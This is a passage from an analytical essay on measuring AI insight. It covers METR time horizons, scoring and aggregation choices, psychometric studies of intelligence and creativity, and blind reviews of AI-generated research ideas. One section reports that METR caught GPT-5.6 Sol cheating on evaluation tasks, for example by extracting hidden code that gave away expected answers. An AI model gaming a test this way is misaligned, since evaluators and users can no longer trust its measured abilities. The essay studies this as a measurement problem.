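| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough and the systems really do win |
| Ability to replace human labour | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Position on Google DeepMind's ladder of levels | No, the systems are on the first rung, "Emerging" |
| An educated adult's full range of abilities | No, their long-term memory is too weak |
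| Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | No, they solve too few of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible or desirable | No verdict |

The claim requires only that AI beat a well-educated adult on many tasks, while the definition based on human abilities requires it to match that adult across the whole range. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a demanding standard. Someone who believes the claim could reply that the stricter definitions use the wrong standard, because a system that does most of what educated adults are paid to do has already passed any test that matters in practice. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument is legitimate, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and says people should make it openly.

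Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the same person wrote the claim, selected the definitions and scored them, and that nobody has yet tested whether independent assessors would reach the same verdicts. The author calls the preprint a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation. Its evidence about AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, so some of the negative verdicts may be out of date. The central point doesn't depend on those verdicts, because the definitions themselves show that winning on many tasks and matching a person on all of them are different requirements.

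### Sampling the tasks

Perhaps the best-known attempt to put AI progress on a single scale comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the AI is usually much faster.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. To find these times, the researchers timed more than 800 attempts by people with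 relevant skills.

A sample like this may not represent the work people care about. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A horizon of several hours therefore describes a system's ability at one kind of work.

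The sample may also be too small in the range that matters most. In 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

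Kwa and colleagues made sure that somebody had completed each of the original tasks at least once. This is sensible, since a model might otherwise fail a task because it was impossible. But it also excludes every problem that nobody has solved, so this suite, like other benchmarks, can't detect ideas that nobody has had before.

### Fixing the scoring rule

A computer program scores all of METR's original tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the researchers' admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. A program can easily check whether code runs thirty times faster, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the idea behind the code is good.

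METR (2026) measured part of this gap in a study published in March. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one. They would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

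That figure already allows for inconsistency among the reviewers. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. So METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turned a 34% approval rate into an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

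The maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected changes had passed the tests but broke something else in the software or didn't solve the original problem, so the rejections were not just a matter of taste.

The study doesn't show that AI systems were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers came from only three projects. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the share may be different today. The study found only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

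The 68% is as informative as the headline result, because it means the maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. They considered more of what makes a change good than the tests did, but they were less consistent. Anyone who wants to score the quality of an insight faces a similar trade-off, and probably a harder one, because programmers at least have shared conventions for good code.

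### Aggregating the results

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each of them eight times. To turn these passes and failures into one number, METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The number β (beta) describes how steeply the chance of success falls. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the expression in brackets as much as going from four hours to eight. A computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the model's results most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large group of similar ones.

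The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate *p*:

*p* horizon = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.58. The model would then succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 28% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, and its 90% horizon would be about seven minutes. "AI can do five-hour tasks" and "AI can do half-hour tasks" are both fair summaries of this curve, even though the 50% horizon is almost eleven times the 80% horizon.

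The formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that result is meaningless. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in every range of task lengths. Even the 50% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The right success rate depends on what people want the system for. Someone who can't easily check the work, or for whom a mistake would be expensive, may need 98% or more. A mathematician looking for a new conjecture might be happy with one good idea in a hundred, as long as she could recognise it.

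The choice of success rate also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's newer suite, where Opus 4.5 has horizons of about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. Its successor, Opus 4.6, has horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half.

Part of that jump may come from the shape of the curve. In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the model's occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

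Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
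|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The results are so far apart because the suite has few long tasks, none of them over 30 hours, and the model cheated on several that would have helped show how long a task it could complete. When METR excluded those attempts, it had no data for these tasks, and when it counted them as successes, too few failures remained for a precise estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

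The best rule depends on the construct. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only the reward an agent collects, so it gives little reason to penalise a trick that works. METR wants to know whether a model can do the work, and a trick doesn't show that it can. But scoring cheating as failure gives a model that could have solved the task honestly the same mark as one that couldn't, so the score doesn't capture Block's distinction between having a capacity and using it.

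What a test result means also depends on the test's conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests a later OpenAI model that must answer without first writing out its reasoning, and estimates a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. This figure and the 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different tasks under different rules. Giving them separate names, as Bridgman advised, would prevent readers from comparing them and concluding that OpenAI's newer model was far weaker.

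### Interpreting the scale

A score can rank systems correctly without measuring how much better one is than another. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

Time horizons don't fully avoid this problem. Twelve hours is more than twice as long as 4.9 hours, but it may not represent more than twice the ability. If hours measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have added 7.1 hours of ability, more than the 4.9 hours from all the AI research that led up to Opus 4.5. The step looks much smaller when counted in doublings. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. Horizons therefore doubled roughly nine times between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5, and only 1.3 times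 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Doublings are probably closer to what people mean by ability, because small differences between people can produce large differences in time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. The maintainers knew the code, and nobody would call them 18 times as intelligent as the contractors. A task's length also depends on who is timed. If METR had timed maintainers on these problems, the task lengths and the AI's horizon on them would both have been much shorter.

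Even doublings may not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

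The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. It resembles an IQ score in that it relies on the tendency of systems that do well on one test to do well on others. Its formula has much the same form as METR's:

expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores, so it can compare systems tested on different benchmarks.

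Suppose System B scores 60% on a benchmark, System A 95% and A's successor 99%. If α is 1, their capabilities are about 0.4, 2.9 and 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The successor's lead over A is then about two-thirds as large as A's lead over B, compared with only about a ninth as large in percentage points. The order is the same either way. Epoch uses this curve because it is conventional, and a different curve might fit the scores about as well but give different distances.

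The units are arbitrary too. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale, so a system that scores 150 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 125. The choice of benchmarks can also distort the trend. As models have become better at reasoning, researchers have written more tests of reasoning, so a sudden rise in the index could partly reflect new tests that suit the new models.

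This matters little for ranking systems, but a great deal for the claim that AI progress is speeding up, because that claim depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Money is another possible unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars can be meaningfully added together, unlike exam marks, and this measure counts partial progress. But if AI became cheaper to run, its expenditure horizon would tend to rise even if its ideas were no better.

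### Harder tasks and real work

Cronbach and Meehl would ask whether a system's time horizon predicts its performance elsewhere. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than those forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Bridgman might object that Naam compares two different quantities, since the companies' tasks and standards of success differ from METR's. That objection is a good reason not to treat the gap as an exact figure, but it doesn't justify reading METR's horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in real research.

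METR has since added harder tasks and published its latest results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

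That last result comes much closer to measuring the quality of ideas than a pass rate does, but it depends on the judgement of METR's staff, just as the March study depended on the maintainers' judgement. Readers would also need to know how many designs by human researchers the same staff would have found useful in order to interpret it.

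## How well test scores predict insight in people

AI models' judgement may lag behind their coding, but people who are strong in one mental ability are usually strong in others. Psychologists have studied whether this holds for insight by giving people puzzles, asking them for ideas, following gifted children into middle age and counting scientists' successful papers.

### Puzzles that need a new approach

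The water lilies on a lake double in area every 24 hours. The summer begins with one lily, and after 60 days the lilies cover the whole lake. On which day do they cover half of it? The answer is day 59, which is obvious once one works backwards from the last day, though it is tempting to halve 60 instead.

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) used this puzzle and others like it to test whether such solutions come suddenly. Every 15 seconds, solvers marked a point on a line between "cold" and "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer. In the main experiment, 39 students gave usable ratings. Their ratings climbed gradually on school algebra problems but hardly rose on insight problems until the answer came.

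The difference was real but moderate, at about 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that ratings always climbed more on algebra. A smaller experiment comparing insight problems with multi-step puzzles gave about 0.26. Students were also poor at predicting which insight problems they would solve. They expected to solve 59% but solved 34%.

Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted they had no clear criterion for choosing insight problems. They proposed instead that a problem counts as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's ratings stay flat until the solution. This definition avoids the circularity described in section 1, but it concerns only how solving feels and leaves open whether sudden solutions depend on the abilities that intelligence tests measure.

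People's ability to solve insight problems seems to depend heavily on the reasoning and memory abilities that tests measure. In *Much Ado About Aha!*, Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018) gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, four tests of fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar material) and 13 tests of working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). Working memory predicted 52% of the differences between people in solving insight problems. Reasoning and insight-problem solving shared 85% of their variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The link with working memory was just as strong for problems that people reported solving in a flash as for the others.

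Some psychologists think this is incomplete. *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* (DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth, 2017), a reply to an earlier paper by the same pair, cites evidence that people sometimes have more insights when they control their attention less tightly. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* describes a study in which working memory was equally related to solving insight problems and ordinary problems, but divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, was related only to solving insight problems.

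Even a perfect correlation here would show little about insight in the scientist's sense, because somebody already knew the answers to these puzzles, as with Chollet's.

### Tests of creative ideas

Tests of divergent thinking have no answer key. The most common one asks people for unusual uses of an everyday object, and researchers count the ideas or rate their originality.

In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies of 45,880 people and found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking scores, according to the test publisher RIOT IQ (2026). *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies and 34,610 people and found an average of 0.25. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 58% of people with above-average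 intelligence scores also have above-average divergent thinking scores, compared with 50% if there were no link.

The increase from 0.17 to 0.25 doesn't show that the link has grown, because Gerwig and colleagues corrected for unreliable tests, which lower the measured correlation. Where a study reported no reliabilities, they assumed 0.78 and 0.79. With those values, the correction divides a correlation by √(0.78 × 0.79), or about 0.785, which would raise Kim's 0.17 to 0.22.

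The correlation also depends on how researchers run and score the creativity test. Intelligence correlated 0.20 with the number of ideas people produced, and significantly more with the originality of those ideas. When researchers asked people to be creative, under test conditions, and scored originality, the correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37. When they presented the test as a game with no time limit, the correlation was not significant. Intelligence therefore seems to help people more with the originality of their ideas than with the number. But these tests involve tasks such as finding original uses for a brick, which is very different from developing a theory that changes a science.

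### The threshold claim and restriction of range

According to a popular claim, intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. If this were true, test scores would not help predict which of two scientists with IQs above 120 is more likely to have an important idea.

One reason people believe it is that correlations do tend to be weaker among the able. But this can happen even if ability matters just as much at the top. Suppose eight people take an intelligence test, and judges rate their ideas:

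| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Idea rating | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The correlation between test score and rating is 0.75 across all eight people but only 0.49 among the four with the highest test scores. The best-fitting line rises by ten rating points for every ten test points in both groups, so a higher test score predicts as large a gain in rating among the top four as across all eight. The correlation is lower among the top four because of what statisticians call restriction of range. Their test scores differ less, while the other influences on their ideas vary just as much and so account for more of the differences in their ratings.

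If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is constant, a formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the whole population, *r′* is the correlation in the selected group, and *u* is the spread of test scores in that group divided by their spread in the population. For people with IQs above 120, *u* is about 0.40, and for everyone else it is about 0.85. A correlation of 0.25 would shrink to 0.21 below 120 and to 0.10 above it, even if the underlying relationship had no threshold.

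Kim grouped studies by their participants' average IQ and found a correlation of 0.24 in studies with averages below 120 and 0.20 in those with averages above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gerwig and colleagues think this method is unsuited to the question, because a study whose participants average 115 will include many people above 120.

A better method is to look for a bend in the line, which restriction of range alone would not produce. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, studied 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13 and found a bend at an IQ of about 109 for the number and variety of ideas, and at about 117 for originality. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026) places the bend near 102. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (2020) applied three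 methods to two sets of data and found no compelling evidence of any threshold. If there were a single point above which intelligence stopped helping, these studies should agree more closely on where it is.

The weaker claim that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity could still be true despite this evidence. It implies that very few people with low scores will do highly creative work, but not that extra intelligence stops helping at a score of 120.

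### Gifted children as adults

The best evidence about real achievement comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed over 5,000 talented people. Most of them took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by the age of 13. Few children that young get full marks on an exam for 17-year-olds, so their scores can distinguish the very able from the extremely able.

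In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability, into quarters by their childhood scores and compared their careers more than 25 years later. About 13% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with about 5% of the bottom quarter and 1% of the general population. The top quarter's odds of holding a patent were therefore about three times the bottom quarter's. For publications, the top quarter's odds were 4.5 to 5 times as high, according to RIOT IQ's *is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*.

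High scorers' greater achievement doesn't seem to be explained only by their attending better universities or staying there longer. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 participants and compared people with the same level of degree. Among those whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, the proportion with a patent or scientific publication rose with their early mathematics score. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings after allowing for the quality of the university. This is strong evidence against a threshold above which higher scores make no difference, at least for achievement in science and technology.

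Yet a high score doesn't guarantee that someone will go on to invent things or publish research. Lubinski and Benbow also describe 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By middle age, 15% of them had a patent and 24% had a peer-reviewed publication. These rates are far above the general population's, but about three-quarters of the group had published no peer-reviewed research, many no doubt because they had chosen other careers. Careers also varied widely in a similar group from Duke University, which included a person with 43 patents and a professional poker player.

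Patents and publications are also imperfect evidence of insight, because many describe small improvements and some great ideas appear in neither. Researchers who used wider measures of creative achievement have found a weaker link with test scores. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16. The link was stronger for science than for the arts.

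A person's strengths affect what kind of ideas they have as well as how many. Lubinski and Benbow report on 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, such as picturing how objects fit together. By age 48, 160 of them had published or patented something. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which field they had contributed to, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. A single intelligence score would have hidden much of this pattern.

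In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began a famous study of gifted children. None of the roughly 1,500 children he selected won a Nobel Prize, but two he rejected because their scores were too low, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won the prize in physics. Alvarez was about ten when he took the test, according to Nautilus. His prize was for work on bubble chambers, which make the tracks of subatomic particles visible.

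Terman's failure to select two future Nobel laureates doesn't show that intelligence tests can't identify genius, though people often cite it as proof. *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) simulated his selection from a population of 168,000 and concluded that he was unlikely to find a future laureate even if IQ was related to winning. A rough calculation shows why. Terman chose slightly under 1% of the children. If a future laureate was 20 times as likely as the average child to be chosen, each of the two had only about an 18% chance, and Terman had about a 67% chance of missing both.

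The episode shows that a person can do great physics without having reached the score Terman required in childhood, but not that the scores were irrelevant.

### Attempts and hits

Some of the variation in insight that test scores fail to predict may be luck. The psychologist Dean Simonton argued that a scientist's number of hits, meaning works that other scientists recognise as important, rises in proportion to the number of works the scientist produces. If 5% of papers are hits, someone who writes 20 can expect one hit, and someone who writes 100 can expect five.

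*Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* sets out two further predictions. The share of a scientist's papers that are hits shouldn't depend on how many papers they write. The number of hits should also vary most among the most productive scientists, because chance variation adds up over more papers.

Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, compared different years in the careers of individual members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In years when a member published more papers, their most cited paper had more citations and their least cited paper had fewer. We would expect this from Simonton's account, because someone who rolls more dice will usually get a higher maximum and a lower minimum.

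Other evidence counts against him. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* cites research in which productive academics also had a higher proportion of highly cited papers. Some people may be both more productive and better at choosing problems. Success may also attract attention and funding, which make later papers easier to write and more likely to be cited. These explanations are hard to separate using citations, which measure recognition as well as quality.

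If Simonton is even partly right, no test could predict insight very well. Suppose scientists average one hit each, and the number expected from each scientist's ability and effort has a standard deviation of 0.5. Differences in ability and effort then contribute a variance of 0.25, and luck adds about 1. A test that measured every scientist's expected number of hits perfectly would still correlate only about 0.45 with the number they actually had. A correlation of 0.16 looks less weak when compared with that limit instead of with 1.

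### How far the two separate, and why AI may differ

In people, task ability and insight are related but far from interchangeable. Task ability correlates at about 0.9 with success on puzzles with known answers, about 0.25 with scores on tests of creative ideas, and about 0.16 with creative achievement. Luck, careers outside research and poor measures of creativity cause some of that decline, so the two lower correlations probably understate how much ability helps. Personality and interests also matter. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) rejects the claim that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level, and still finds that interests and preferences about how to live affect what even the most gifted people achieve. If all we know about a scientist is a very high test score, we can reasonably expect more good ideas than average, but a major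 insight is still unlikely.

We can't assume that these correlations hold for AI. They describe differences between people, who have similar brains and learn in broadly similar ways. If Chuderski and Jastrzębski are right, working memory largely explains why people who reason well also solve insight problems. An AI system can have a vast amount of text available at once, so it may not share the working memory limit that makes these abilities correlate in people.

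Chollet's point about chess programs applies to exam scores too. Developers can train an AI system on millions of questions like those on the SAT, which nobody had done with the children who took it, so the system's score need not indicate the same other abilities. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in mathematics, for instance, but not in fluency of ideas. AI systems' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but this is little evidence about their ability to produce new ideas, which benchmarks can't score.

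Test scores could also predict insight less well in people than in AI. Boredom, poverty or other interests can keep a brilliant person from ever trying to make a discovery, whereas an AI system works on whatever its users ask. It can also make far more attempts. If one in a thousand of its conjectures were good, 100,000 conjectures would include about 100 good ones, though someone would have to pick them out from the rest.

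## Judging the ideas that AI systems produce

In February 2025, Cole Wyeth, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, claimed that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked readers for counterexamples and began with one he had heard second-hand. A chemist couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work and asked an LLM for help. The LLM gave a plausible explanation and suggested a change that solved the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it was already on the internet, but he couldn't find it even once he knew what to look for.

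Readers offered more examples, and others objected to most of them. They said that some of the ideas might already have been in the training data, or might be wrong or unimportant. In other cases, they said, people had done much of the work, or the model had failed many times first. Almost any example is open to at least one of these objections, so anyone testing whether a system has insights needs to settle these points in advance.

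### What would count as an AI insight

The chemist's failed search is weak evidence that the idea was new, since nobody can search everything an LLM was trained on. Demski had another reason to think that LLMs can go beyond their training data. In one experiment, researchers gave a model extra training on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model identified the city as Paris. It had combined scattered facts to reach a conclusion that was in none of them. Demski admitted that the experiment was artificial, because people already knew the answer.

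The requirement that an idea be absent from the training data can also mean two things. If it means that nobody had stated the idea, an LLM could meet it by connecting two published findings. If it means that the ideas and findings it builds on must be absent too, hardly any human idea would qualify. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explained laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already published.

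Correctness is easier to define but can take a long time to establish. One reader mentioned the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said OpenAI's o1-pro had given him a novel idea for immunotherapy. Another asked whether the idea had solved a real problem and worked. Unutmaz was an expert but also an enthusiastic early tester of OpenAI's models, so the second reader wanted experiments or the agreement of specialists outside the project.

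Importance is harder to define. A reader suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The reader conceded that the problem wasn't hugely important, though mathematicians had already been interested in it. Wyeth said he would accept a proof of any open mathematical conjecture, provided nobody had invented it for the purpose. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that what researchers find interesting depends partly on fashion and their sense of beauty, and predicts that some experts will call an AI output groundbreaking while others call it obvious.

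FunSearch also raised the question of autonomy. Its LLM wrote millions of programs as part of a larger search, and only a few produced the 512 points. A sceptical reply described the LLM as one component of a machine that engineers had built for this kind of problem.

Another example was a mathematics paper that Ghrist, Gould and Lopez produced with the help of LLMs. The models contributed an interesting conjecture and a clearer proof of it than the mathematicians' own, but they also wrote many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians had to pick out the good one. The commenter who raised this case argued that both the models and the mathematicians deserved credit. Mathematicians also reach insights by trial and error (see section 2), so when an LLM proposes candidates and a person filters them, the two are sharing work that one person usually does alone. People who give the LLM no credit until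 it can do all of this work will mistake gradual progress for a sudden leap in AI ability.

This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much credit each side deserves. If a random generator of conjectures would have helped the authors just as much, the LLM deserves very little. Wyeth replied that people had proved the results first and that the results might not have been new anyway. He would be convinced if mathematicians who worked with LLMs began to outcompete those who worked alone. That comparison would measure what LLMs add without anyone having to divide up the credit for a particular idea. Autonomy matters for a forecast that AI will replace scientists, but much less for a forecast that science will speed up.

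A single real example is enough to refute "precisely zero", but it shows little about how often LLMs have insights. Measuring that requires counting the failures too. Terence Tao, whose idea of artificial cleverness section 2 discussed, said in Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao* that AI tools had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But he added that in systematic studies a tool's chance of solving any given problem was only 1% or 2%, and that people mostly heard about the successes. Newer systems may well have a higher rate, but measuring it still requires counting all their attempts.

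Later replies to Demski list cases from 2026, including the Erdős problems, an open problem about hypergraphs (generalised networks) and part of a theorem in one of Tao's own papers. These cases make Wyeth's original wording much harder to defend, though all are in mathematics, where correctness is easiest to check. Wyeth later made a bet about what AI would achieve, which forced him to be more specific.

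### Rating ideas without knowing their source

An experiment can provide the count that anecdotes lack. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers who study AI and language to each write one research proposal within ten days. They matched each proposal with one on the same topic from a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program looked up existing papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si also chose a second set of 49 by hand from the program's output.

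An LLM rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. Then 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where each had come from, and gave these average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
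| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in each of three analyses, but moderate in size. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI-ranked idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time.

The two sides didn't compete on equal terms. The researchers submitted one idea each, and 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. On average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary by their own standards. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that such an experiment compares whole processes of generating and selecting ideas, and recommends that researchers report how many ideas each side started with. The imbalance may not matter to someone who wants to know what AI can deliver, since AI can easily produce thousands of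 ideas. But the result doesn't show that a typical AI idea was more novel than a typical human one, let alone that AI ideas beat the researchers' best. The AI also had fewer ideas to choose from than the figure of 4,000 suggests, because only about 200 of them were distinct.

The reviewers often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figures for completed papers at two large AI conferences were 66% and 72%. The reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so a proposal that sounded new could do well even if it was impractical.

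### Scores after the ideas were carried out

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 other researchers to test. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

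| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. Some of the final differences become significant if every review counts as separate evidence, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

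The drop is more likely to come from the way the program chose its proposals than from careless work on the AI projects. Reviewers gave both groups almost identical marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, although people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. The program picked the proposals that looked best on paper from a large pool, which favours those whose appeal is misleading as well as those that are good. In most cases, scores before the experiments were only weakly correlated with scores afterwards. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

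These results come from one narrow field and a model released in June 2024, so they are weak evidence of how good current systems' ideas are. They are more useful for assessing the method of judging, because reviewers in 2026 have the same difficulty telling from a proposal whether an idea will work.

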